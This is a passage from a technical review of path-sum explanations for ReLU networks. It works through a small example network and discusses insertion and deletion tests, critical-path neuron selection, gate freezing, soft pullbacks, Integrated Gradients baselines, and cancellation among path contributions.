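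Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so they can't check whether the numbers in an explanation are right. For the example network at (1, 4), with zeros in place of the blurred image, gradient×input gives −2 and 0 for the two inputs, while the selected paths give −1 and +4. Both rank $x_2$ first. Insertion therefore takes the output from 1 to 5 and then to 3 for both explanations, and deletion takes it from 3 to 1, where it stays. The two explanations get identical scores, although only the selected paths give $x_2$ a nonzero contribution.

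The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet-50 and found that the methods' deletion ranking changed with the replacement. It also proves that this happens even for a linear model. Setting an input to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so gradient×input gives the best order. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends on the input's weight but not its value, so the plain gradient is best.

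The insertion ranking was more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were unlike ordinary photographs. For deletion, 80% came from images that were still fairly normal. The selected paths therefore did best on the test that relies more on unnatural images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds that such tests are also sensitive to how many pixels change at each step and which class's score they track. The lead of 0.008 on VGG-16 is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better than Guided Grad-CAM.

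A partly restored image can also reach a high score through neurons other than those that produced the original prediction. In the example, $b$ is on at (1, 4) but off at (0, 4), where the output is 5.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) measured this effect in image classifiers. They built a method that searches directly for the pixel order with the highest insertion score. For each image, they found a group of channels whose removal cut the probability of the original prediction by more than half. When they removed the same channels during the insertion test, about 79% to 82% of the score remained, so most of the score didn't depend on the channels that had supported the original prediction.

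Lim and colleagues don't optimize the insertion score, so their results may not have this problem. Still, a high score can't confirm that the selected neurons are the ones the network relied on. Removing those neurons and running the network again would be a more direct test.

### Keeping the prediction with fewer neurons

Earlier methods ran the network with only some of its neurons to find the smallest group that would still produce the same prediction.

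*Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called Distillation Guided Routing. It multiplies the output of every channel by an adjustable number that starts at 1. For each image, the method adjusts these multipliers over 30 steps to bring as many as possible to 0 while keeping the network's predicted probabilities close to the originals. On VGG-16, it needed 13.5% of the channels on average to keep the top prediction. Two simpler methods, which removed the smallest weights or outputs first, needed about 89%.

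The method is designed to preserve the top prediction, so the reduced network's accuracy is weak evidence that the method chose the right channels. Removing the chosen channels from the full network is a better test. Removing the top 1% of them, which is 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy from 70.79% to 36.95%. But the multipliers can be as high as 10, so the reduced network may amplify some channels well beyond their original strength. Its paths then contribute different amounts than they did in the original path sum.

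*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) chose neurons for a whole class instead of a single image. With 90% fewer neurons in the higher layers, the reduced networks recognized 98.6% of the images in their class but also accepted 11.0% of those outside it. If one image in ten belonged to the class, about half of the accepted images would be from outside it. A likely reason for these errors is that the removed neurons had supplied evidence against the class, as $b$ does in the example network.

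*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also defines the critical neurons as the smallest group that maintains the prediction, and makes the search easier by choosing whole channels. Under this definition, the explanation can leave out the inputs. Suppose we only require the example network's output at (1, 4) to stay positive. If we delete $a$ and $b$, neuron $c$ still receives its bias of 2 and the output is 1. The smallest group is therefore $c$ alone, and the only active paths left start at biases.

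Deleting neurons can also turn on others that were off. At (4, 5), neuron $a$ outputs 1 and $b$ outputs 5, so $c$ receives 1 − 5 + 2 = −2 and is off. If we delete $b$, neuron $c$ receives 3 and switches on. A method that deletes neurons could then count $c$ as critical, although $c$ contributed nothing to the original output.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, looked for selected neurons that were originally off in VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet images and keeping a tenth of the neurons each time. To test the worst case, they built an algorithm that deliberately seeks out such neurons, which made up about 69% of its selection. For Distillation Guided Routing with its usual starting values, the figure was only about 8%. With random starting values, its selections moved much further from the neurons that were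 originally on.

### Keeping the largest contributions

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by their contributions to the output. Their simplest measure is the absolute value of the total contribution of all paths through a neuron, which at (1, 4) is 4 for $c$, 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Closed neurons get 0, so choosing the neurons with the largest values leaves them out. Because the measure ignores signs, this selection can keep a neuron that strongly opposes the prediction, which Lim and colleagues' algorithm would usually drop.

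They also treat the unselected neurons differently, holding them at their values for the original image, so no gate changes at that image. In the example, $b$ stays at 1 and contributes a constant −1. The table compares several selections at (1, 4). Its "Constants" column includes the contributions of the biases and of any neurons held fixed.

| Neurons kept | Other neurons | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constants | Total |
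|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | none | −2 | 0 | +5 | 3 |
| $a$, $c$ | $b$ left out | −1 | +4 | +1 | 4 |
| $a$, $c$ | $b$ held at 1 | −1 | +4 | 0 | 3 |
| $c$ | $a$ and $b$ deleted | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Holding $b$ fixed gives the correct output at (1, 4), so the explanation is short and complete there. But it incorrectly predicts that changing the input to (1, 5) raises the output to 4, when the network's output stays at 3.

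Khakzar and colleagues used the gradient of this simplified network as a heat map. They tested it by removing the most important pixels and retraining, as Srinivas and Fleuret did with FullGrad. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary gradient scored 0.728 and the gradient through the selected neurons scored 0.580. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the scores were 0.269 and 0.117. Since both maps are gradients, the improvement comes from selecting neurons.

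The improvement only brought the method to about the level of Grad-CAM, which scored 0.584 and 0.096. Smoothing the maps also helped. It lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 0.574 to 0.524 for a second version of the method, which measures contributions with Integrated Gradients. A better score on this test can therefore come from smoother maps as well as from a better choice of neurons.

### Groups of channels that work together

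The methods so far select neurons separately for each image or class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents CODEC, a method that looks for groups of channels that contribute together across many images. CODEC first uses Integrated Gradients to measure how much each channel in a layer contributes to the top class score. The paper does this for ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

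CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns called modes. Each mode assigns a weight to every channel. The rebuilt lists accounted for an average of about 85% of the variation in the contributions across all layers. Many modes closely matched particular classes, even though the autoencoder received no class labels.

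To test whether the network depends on the modes, Melander and colleagues removed the modes' most important channels. For the class "black widow", they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that matched the class best. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified the important channels more reliably than modes based on the channels' outputs alone.

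These experiments change the network directly, so they provide stronger evidence that the channels affect the output than a heat map does. But they measure accuracy over many images of a class, and a particular photograph of a black widow might depend on other channels. The results were also weaker for a vision transformer, an image classifier built around attention. Removing an entire attention layer or fully connected layer from one of its blocks lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection still carried information from earlier blocks.

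CODEC can show what a mode responds to by multiplying each pixel by the part of the gradient that passes through the mode's main channels. In a ReLU network, this gives the total contribution of the active input paths through those channels. Two modes associated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images from other classes.

CODEC's modes account for an output only partially. The contributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the output minus the output at a baseline, which is 3 − 1 = 2 for the example network at (1, 4) with a baseline of (0, 0). Melander and colleagues then build the modes only from channels with a positive total, and the autoencoder reproduces these only approximately.

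Summing a channel's contributions over positions also hides cancellation. A channel that contributes +10 in some parts of an image and −9 in others enters the analysis as +1, while one with +9 and −10 sums to −1 and enters as 0. Melander and colleagues found that positive and negative contributions within a channel were closely matched in size in the early layers of ResNet-50 and less so in later ones. A mode in an early layer may therefore represent only a small difference between large, opposing contributions.

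## What the gates decide and the sum takes as given

Gradient×input, FullGrad and explanations built from a few chosen paths all start after the network has run and set its gates. The path sum breaks down the output for those gate settings but doesn't show why the gates are open, so it can't show what happens when a change to the input or the network flips one.

### Two predictions that fail

At (1, 4), all three gates of the example network are open and the output is $-2x_1 + 5$. If the gates were frozen, lowering $x_2$ from 4 to 2 would leave the output at 3, because $x_2$ isn't in this formula. In the actual network, the output falls to 2, because neuron $b$'s gate closes when $x_2$ drops below 3 and the formula no longer holds.

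Changing the network can also flip a gate, even if the input stays the same. At (1, 10), neuron $a$ outputs 9, $b$ outputs 7, $c$ receives 4 and the output is again 3. If we remove $a$, $c$ receives −7 + 2 = −5 and its gate closes, which leaves only the output bias of −1. The output therefore falls by 4, although the paths through $a$ contribute −1 + 10 + 0 = 9. Subtracting those contributions from the original output would give 3 − 9 = −6, because it treats $c$'s gate as still open.

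The same calculation works at (1, 4), where $a$ contributes 3. Removing $a$ takes the output from 3 to 0, as the sum predicts, because $c$ still receives −1 + 2 = 1. Both inputs are in the same linear region and have the same active paths, but they differ in how close $c$ comes to closing when $a$ is removed, and you can't see this from any single term in the sum.

Dropping the bias terms with frozen gates has the same weakness, as does holding attention fixed in a language model.

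### A path sum for each gate

A neuron's weighted sum is the total of all path contributions that end there, so we can explain its gate with a separate path sum. At (1, 2), the path sum for neuron $b$ is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. Both inputs contribute positively, but the bias outweighs them and the gate stays closed. The path sum for the output doesn't show this, because every path through $b$ contributes 0. At (1, 4), the two extra units of $x_2$ make the sum for $b$ positive, which opens the gate.

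This makes the explanation much longer. The digit classifier with four hidden layers of 128 neurons has 512 gates, so fully explaining one class score would take 512 more path sums. The sums for later neurons again take the earlier gates as given, and only the first-layer gates depend directly on the input. OpenBox's conditions for a linear region contain the same information, with one inequality per gate.

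### Keeping the gates and retraining the weights

Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the list of path weights the neural path value. Their neural path feature also has one number per input path, which is the path's input value if the path is active and 0 otherwise. Gonon and colleagues multiply the same two lists to get the output, but their lists also include bias paths.

The features also give a similarity measure for two inputs, called the neural path kernel. In the example network, the neural path feature is (1, 4, 1, 4) at (1, 4) and (1, 2, 0, 0) at (1, 2). The kernel multiplies matching entries of the two features and adds the results, which gives 1 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 9. It always equals the same sum of products for the raw inputs, multiplied by the number of paths from each entry that are active for both inputs. Here that is 9 times 1. Two images are therefore similar by this measure if their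 pixels are similar and they share many active paths.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that this kernel governs training in an idealized network that is infinitely wide and has fixed gates and random starting weights independent of those gates. In that case, the kernel gives, up to a constant factor, how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The gates affect such a network's training only through the number of active paths that each pair of inputs shares.

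For their experiments, they built pairs of networks with the same layout. The first network runs normally and supplies the gates. The second has its own weights but opens and closes its neurons according to the first network's gates, and it produces the answer. They then compared three cases:

- **Random gates.** The first network keeps its random starting weights, and only the second is trained.
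- **Learned gates.** The first network is a copy of a trained ReLU network. The second starts from random weights and learns with these gates fixed for each image.
- **Ordinary network.** A single ReLU network learns its gates and weights together.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. SGD and Adam are standard training algorithms. The last column shows what share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary network is closed by learned gates.

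| Network and data | Training | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.9 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.9 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 86% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.4 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 97% |
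| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude from the last network that almost all useful information is in the gates. The other rows support a weaker claim, because learned gates close only about half the gap for the plain convolutional network trained with SGD.

Random gates also do well. Their 67.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about four fifths of the way from guessing (10%) to the ordinary network's accuracy. Even an untrained network opens similar gates for similar images, and training the weights can make use of this. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed in 2019 that ReLU networks succeed mainly because of their trained weights rather than their gates. Their ordinary networks, which had one hidden layer, did only slightly better than ones with random gates. Learned gates may matter more in deeper networks and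 on harder data.

The experiment shows that, once the gates are known, the second network can relearn the path weights with little loss. The original weights still hold information, because the copied network needs them to compute the gates for every new image. Information "stored in the gates" is therefore stored in the weights, which determine which neurons are open.

This result is still awkward for explanations, because the path sum shows the path weights but takes the gates as given. Replacing the weights with freshly trained ones lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in the best network, while learning the gates raised accuracy by more than 12 points. These figures are averages over a test set, and the relative importance of weights and gates could differ for a single image.

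### Freezing the gates during training

If gates settle early in training, one could stop updating them and train only the path weights, as *GLAI* does. It briefly trains a network with half the usual number of hidden neurons, then freezes that network and uses it only to compute gates. Every path becomes a term in a linear model with its own coefficient, which starts at the old path weight.

Training can then change each path separately, which it can't do in a large ordinary network. The model has far too many paths to keep them all, so the method ranks them by their average absolute contribution over the data and removes the smallest. On average, this changes the output by at most the sum of the removed paths' average absolute contributions.

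*GLAI* reports tests on six tasks in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large pretrained one. On average, training was 1.92 times as fast as for an ordinary network, though results ranged from 3.5 times as fast to slightly slower. On photographs of pets, the method's accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 88.1% for the ordinary network and 90.6% for a linear layer, which has no gates. Because the linear layer did almost as well as the method, this task gives little evidence about gates. Sorting encyclopedia entries by topic gives more, since the method reached 97.9% and the linear layer 95.4%.

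The models also differed in how they were trained. The ordinary networks used SGD, while the path model used Adam with a different setting for limiting large weights. The paper argues that the two models need different training, but part of the speedup could come from the training algorithm rather than the gates.

The method suits networks with one or two hidden layers. With four hidden layers of 128 neurons, it could keep only about 0.004% of the paths if it were to match the size of the original network. It also has no reliable test for when the gates have settled, so the experiments freeze them after a preset amount of training.

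In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, the same six researchers (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) examined whether gates settle first. They proved that for almost any weights and any input, a small enough change in the weights flips no gates. This holds at every stage of training, so it doesn't imply that gates settle early. They therefore tracked 18 combinations of network and dataset. After each training step, they recorded the average change in the weights and the fraction of gates that had flipped on a fixed set of inputs.

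They rescaled each record to its own range and compared the mean heights. On average, the weights' mean height was 3.85 times the gates', meaning changes in the gates died down sooner. The ratio compares two rescaled curves, so it isn't a ratio of times, and a low curve doesn't mean the gates have stopped flipping.

The ratio also varied widely around the average. It was 12 for the language model GPT-2 and 11 for a vision transformer, where the measurement covered only the ReLU layers. For the four fully connected networks, the type that *GLAI* replaces, it was between 0.71 and 1.23. On MNIST, the gates settled later than the weights.

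Another experiment by Lakshminarayanan and Singh suggests that a few gate flips late in training may affect accuracy disproportionately. They copied the gates from a single network at six points in its training and retrained the weights each time. Accuracy rose with each later copy, from 72% for gates copied after 10 passes through the data to 79.4% for gates copied after 60.

### Softening the gates

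At (1, 3.1), neuron $b$'s weighted sum is 0.1, and the output's derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 0. At (1, 2.9), the weighted sum is −0.1, so $b$ is off, and the derivative is 1. The two inputs and their outputs are almost the same, but an explanation that uses the gradient changes abruptly between them.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, address this with a method first known as excitation pullbacks and now as soft pullbacks. The network runs forward as usual, so its output doesn't change. In the backward pass, each ReLU gate of 0 or 1 becomes

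$$\tilde g = \Phi(z/\tau),$$

where $z$ is the neuron's weighted sum, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ sets the amount of softening. A gate with $z = 0$ counts as 0.5, and one with a large positive $z$ as almost 1. This is the probability that the gate would be open if $z$ varied around its current value with a standard deviation of $\tau$.

With $\tau = 0.6$, the value they use, neuron $b$'s gate is 0.43 at (1, 2.9) and 0.57 at (1, 3.1). The coefficient of $x_2$ changes by the same amount, while the ordinary gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Neuron $b$ now affects the explanation even when it is closed, whereas in the path sum every path through a closed neuron contributes zero.

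In exchange, the terms no longer add up exactly. At (1, 4), $b$'s soft gate is 0.95, and the softened input and bias terms total 3.05 instead of 3. The method also treats the gates as if they varied independently, but in the example, lowering $x_2$ pushes both $a$ and $b$ toward closing.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested soft pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of their measures, infidelity, is directly relevant to the failures of frozen gates. To compute it, they replace patches of the image with random values and compare the actual change in the score with the change the explanation predicts, after rescaling the explanation to fit as well as possible. For ResNet-50, the average squared error was 83.3 with the ordinary gradient and 6.0 with the soft pullback.

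The soft pullback was also much more stable. Slight changes to the image altered the pullback by at most 12% of its size on average, compared with 95% for the gradient. It did less well on a test that grays out patches of the image and correlates their importance with the drop in the score, where the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.39.

They then substituted soft pullbacks for gradients in four explanation methods, on three networks and with five measures. Results improved in 46 of these 60 comparisons, worsened in seven, and showed no clear difference in seven. One network is a transformer, where the soft pullback differs from the gradient for reasons besides softening. On the two convolutional networks, where softening is the only difference, 33 of 40 comparisons improved.

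One of the four methods moves the image a few steps in the direction the explanation gives and reruns the network after each step, which updates the gates. With soft pullbacks, its infidelity on ResNet-50 was 5.4, the lowest of all the methods tested. But its explanations for the correct class and a random other class had a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.002 when the same method used gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that different classes share visual features, which could explain some of this overlap.

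Softening the gates favors paths that run through strongly active neurons. A path through three gates of 0.99 keeps 97% of its contribution, while one through three gates of 0.6 keeps 22%. Satkiewicz and colleagues take their results as a sign that networks organize much of their computation along these strong paths. They also suspect most of the strong paths become fixed early in training, but leave this for future work. Better heat maps are only indirect evidence for either idea.

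The paper lists further limits: the experiments cover only image classification, all neurons of one type share the same $\tau$, and the method doesn't model bias contributions explicitly. A soft gate also shows how close a neuron is to switching, but not which inputs or biases brought it there.

### Averaging over gate changes

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, also takes gate changes into account, because it averages the gradient on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

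$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

Each neuron contributes to the gradient only on the part of the line where its gate is open. From (0, 0) to (1, 4), the line passes through the points $(t, 4t)$. Neurons $a$ and $c$ are open along the whole line, and $b$ opens at $t = 0.8$, where its weighted sum, $5t - 4$, becomes positive. The gradient is (−1, 1) for the first 80% of the line and (−2, 0) for the rest, which averages to (−1.2, 0.8). Multiplying by the change in each input gives −1.2 for $x_1$ and +3.2 for $x_2$.

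The path sum gives −2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a large positive share because raising $x_2$ raised the output until $b$ opened at $t = 0.8$. Its shares are higher than the path sum's by 0.8 for $x_1$ and 3.2 for $x_2$, and these differences add up to 4, the contribution of $b$'s bias in the path sum. The bias kept $b$ closed until $t = 0.8$, and Integrated Gradients attributes the effect of that delay to the inputs.

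The same averaging corrects the failed prediction for neuron $a$ at (1, 10). Suppose we hold $b$ at 7 and raise $a$'s output from 0 to 9. Neuron $c$ stays closed until $a$ reaches 5, and then the network's output rises by 1 for each further unit of $a$. The average slope is 4/9, so $a$'s share is 9 × 4/9 = 4, which matches the actual drop from 3 to −1 when we remove $a$.

This works because the baseline is the very situation we want to compare with. With another baseline, the shares at the same input can be quite different:

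| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −1.2 | +3.2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | +4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

With the baseline (1, 2), $x_2$ gets a share of +1, a change that does not appear when the gates are frozen at (1, 4). With (4, 1), both shares have the opposite sign from those with (0, 0). Each row is correct for a different comparison, so the shares mean little unless the reader knows the baseline and has a reason to compare against it. For a photograph, it is often unclear why a black image should be the baseline.

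Gradient×input also depends on a reference point, the value encoded as zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated Gradients gives the same shares in both versions if the baseline stands for the same temperature. Gradient×input generally doesn't, because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

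Using a straight line is also a choice. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 4) by raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives shares of 0 and +2, while the opposite order gives −2 and +4. The shares add up to 2 in every case. Several proofs single out Integrated Gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

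Averaging over distant inputs also does not necessarily help with changes near the image. In tests by Satkiewicz and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 66.8 on ResNet-50, somewhat better than the gradient's 83.3 but far worse than the soft pullback's 6.0. On the transformer, it did worse than the gradient (12.6 compared with 8.9).

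## When identical functions give different path sums

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different path sums. Wang and colleagues' 2024 review of gradient methods lists implementation invariance among the properties people commonly want from an explanation, meaning that models that compute the same function should get the same explanation for the same input. The plain gradient is implementation invariant because a derivative depends only on the function. Path sums lack this property, although some changes to the weights leave them unchanged.

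### Rescaling a neuron

Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and bias of neuron $b$ in the example network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$b = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 + 10x_2 - 40), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.1b + 2).$$

At (1, 4), $b$ now outputs 10 instead of 1, but $c$ still receives −1 from it. The path from $x_2$ through $b$ has a weight of 10 × −0.1 = −1, as before, and the bias of $b$ still contributes −40 × −0.1 = +4. The same holds for any hidden neuron and any positive factor $\lambda$. Each path through the neuron uses one outgoing weight and either one incoming weight or the bias, so $\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$ cancel. The neuron's weighted sum also keeps its sign, so its gate doesn't change, whereas a negative factor would flip it.

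Gonon and colleagues therefore treat the list of path products as an intermediate step between the weights and the function. By rescaling one of two networks, we can make the ordinary distance between their weights as large as we like without changing what either network computes or the distance between their path products.

Explanations built from path contributions share this invariance, but explanations that use a neuron's raw output don't. At (1, 4), for example, the rescaling changes $b$'s output from the smallest of the three neurons to the largest. The soft pullbacks of Satkiewicz and colleagues also depend on the scale, because they divide every weighted sum by the same constant, 0.6. The soft gate of $b$ at (1, 4) is 0.95 in the original network, 0.57 if we scale $b$ down by a factor of ten, and almost exactly 1 if we scale it up by ten.

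Inputs can be rescaled too. Recording a length in centimeters instead of meters multiplies the input by 100, and dividing its weights by 100 keeps every contribution the same.

### Moving the input's zero

Changing where the input scale starts is a different matter. Suppose we record each input as its difference from (1, 4), so that $u_1 = x_1 - 1$ and $u_2 = x_2 - 4$. To keep the outputs the same, we move the difference into the first-layer biases:

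$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(-u_1 + u_2 + 3), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + 1).$$

The old input (1, 4) is now (0, 0), so every input path contributes 0. The biases of $a$, $b$, $c$ and the output contribute +3, −1, +2 and −1, for a total of 3. Before the shift, the inputs contributed −2 and the biases +5. The new network is a different function of the numbers it receives, but it gives every example the same output as the old one.

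In general, if we move the zero to a point $r$, the total for input $j$ becomes

$$(x_j - r_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j},$$

and the first-layer biases absorb the difference. With $r_1 = 2$, the total for $x_1$ at (1, 4) is +2 instead of −2. The sign of an input's contribution therefore depends on the encoding.

Programmers often choose the input encoding for convenience. Some image networks receive pixel values from 0 to 1, others receive values from −1 to 1, and many receive values with the average of the training data subtracted. A black pixel contributes nothing in the first encoding, where its value is 0, but it can contribute a lot in the others.

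Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested explanation methods for this problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They compared a digit classifier with a second network that took the same inputs shifted by a constant. The second network's first-layer biases cancelled the shift, so both networks had the same outputs and gradients. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a modified version of it, gave the same heat maps for both networks. Gradient×input and a common form of LRP gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave different heat maps with a baseline of all zeros but the same ones with a black image as the baseline, because the black image shifts along with the data.

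One reply is that zero sometimes has a meaning. If an input is the dose of a drug or the number of times a word occurs in a text, zero means that the drug or word is absent, so a contribution of 0 is reasonable. For handwritten digits, zero can stand for paper without ink. This justification has to come from the data, because the network works equally well with any choice of zero. It is much weaker for photographs, where a black pixel may be part of the object.

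A coarser path sum avoids the problem. The shift only moves contributions between the inputs and the first-layer biases, so the totals that enter at $a$ and $b$ are +3 and −1 under both encodings. Lim and colleagues' one-way paths combine the inputs with the first neuron's bias, so their totals don't change. Neither do the sums that Grabska-Barwińska computes at later layers. But these totals don't show how much each input contributes.

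We can't avoid the choice by requiring the input terms alone to add up to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that this requirement contradicts the requirement that an input that never affects the output gets 0. Consider a model that always outputs 5. No input affects it, so every input gets 0, but the terms would have to add up to 5. A path sum avoids the contradiction by assigning the 5 to biases, while a baseline method explains only the difference from the output at the baseline, which is 0.

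### Different wirings for the same function

Even with a fixed encoding, the path sum depends on how the network is wired. For example, two small networks with one skip connection and one hidden neuron each compute the smaller of two positive inputs, $p$ and $q$:

$$y = p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p).$$

Both networks output 3 at $p = 5$, $q = 3$. In the first network, the hidden neuron is on, and the paths contribute +5, −5 and +3. In the second, the hidden neuron is off, and the only active path contributes +3. Neither network has any unnecessary parts, yet the absolute values of the contributions add up to 13 in the first and 3 in the second.

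In both networks, the contributions total 0 for $p$ and 3 for $q$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* proposed a different division in 2017. Its RevealCancel rule measures the effect of a neuron's positive inputs with and without the negative ones, averages the two results, and does the same for the negative inputs. With a baseline of zero, it gives $p$ and $q$ 1.5 each in both networks. The rule reveals an influence of $p$ that cancels in the gradient, but it needs a baseline.

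We can also make the path terms as large as we like without changing the function. Suppose we add two identical neurons to the first layer of the example network, each computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and connect them to $c$ with weights of +100 and −100. Their contributions to $c$ cancel at every input, but at (1, 4) the individual paths contribute +100 and −100 from $x_1$, and +400 and −400 from $x_2$. The table compares this network with the earlier versions at the same input.

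| Version of the network | Total from $x_1$ | Total from $x_2$ | Total from biases | Total size of all terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 0 | +5 | 17 | 3 |
| $b$ rescaled by 10 | −2 | 0 | +5 | 17 | 3 |
| Zero moved to (1, 4) | 0 | 0 | +3 | 7 | 3 |
| Two canceling neurons added | −2 | 0 | +5 | 1,017 | 3 |

Once the encoding is fixed, the function determines the total for each input wherever the gradient exists. It also determines the combined total for all biases, which is the output minus the input totals, but not how that total divides among the biases. For instance, we could replace an output bias of −1 with a neuron in the second hidden layer that has no incoming connections, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1. The function would stay the same, but the contribution of −1 would now come from a bias in the second hidden layer instead of the output layer.

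Whether this is a flaw depends on what the path sums are meant to explain. The +500 and −500 through the two added neurons are a misleading measure of how much the inputs matter to the function. But they correctly describe the network, because deleting one of the two neurons would change what $c$ receives by 500. An explanation of how a particular network computes its answer should differ between networks with different wirings, even if they compute the same function.

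### How much trained networks cancel

Dividing the total size of the contributions by the size of the output gives a measure of cancellation. At (1, 4), this is 17/3, or about 5.7. A ratio of 1 means no terms have opposite signs. When the ratio is high, a modest change in some terms can change the output a lot. For example, if the positive contributions at (1, 4) grew by 10%, from 10 to 11, the output would grow by a third.

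The ratio can differ between networks that compute the same function. It is 2.3 after we shift the input's zero and 339 after we add the two neurons. It also depends on the score we explain. Adding 100 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but in the example it would lower the ratio to 115/103, or about 1.1.

Gonon and colleagues added up the absolute values of all path products in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and got $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. This covers 1,000 class scores, so the average is about $10^{27}$ per class. By comparison, the gazelle scores of the classifiers that Grabska-Barwińska studied were around 20. The sum includes inactive paths, so it overstates the total for any single image. But if only one path in a million were active, and the active paths were of average size, the total would still be about $10^{21}$ per class, and almost all of it would have to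 cancel.

Each path is tiny by comparison. Gonon and colleagues also report the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the path products, which is 0.0000072. No single path product can be larger than this. An explanation that lists the few largest paths of this ResNet-18 would therefore account for almost none of its score.

The network can still compute its output accurately because it never computes the path terms separately. Each neuron adds up its inputs before passing on a single number. If we computed each term separately in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, and then added them, rounding errors could be larger than the result.

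Gonon and colleagues then pruned the network in 19 rounds. The sum fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 in each round, reaching about $10^{17}$. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate than the original, so good predictions don't require path terms of the original size.

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found similarly large numbers when they rewrote trained networks. They split a ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, and subtracting the second network's output from the first's gives the original output. The first network carries the positive parts and the second carries the negative parts, so nothing cancels until the subtraction. In the example at (1, 4), the two outputs are 10 and 7, the same as the positive and negative totals of the path sum.

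At (1, 2), Zimmermann and Loho's method gives 8 and 6, while the path sum's totals are 4 and −2. The extra 4 on each side appears because both split networks carry the same amount for neuron $b$, even though it is closed. Large values in the split networks therefore partly reflect closed neurons rather than cancellation among active paths. In deep networks, the values grew so quickly that Zimmermann and Loho used 64-bit arithmetic and divided a layer's values by 10 whenever one exceeded 10.

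The split networks make the same predictions as the original, but their heat maps differ. On VGG-16, the best split-network map scored 0.651 on a measure of how much of the map falls on the object, compared with 0.580 for the corresponding method on the original network. On one of the pixel-removal tests, the original network's map did better, 0.317 to 0.300. Zimmermann and Loho also modified the backward pass to keep its numbers manageable, so the differences don't come from splitting the network alone.

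### Noisy gradients in deep networks

Strong cancellation doesn't require training. In a network with random weights, the path weights have random signs, so the sum of $n$ of them typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $n$. In the digit classifier with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, each pixel has about 17 million active paths if half the neurons are on. If the weights follow a bell curve, the absolute values add up to roughly 1,300 times the typical size of the pixel's gradient. A high ratio between the two sums isn't evidence that a network has learned to weigh evidence for and against a class.

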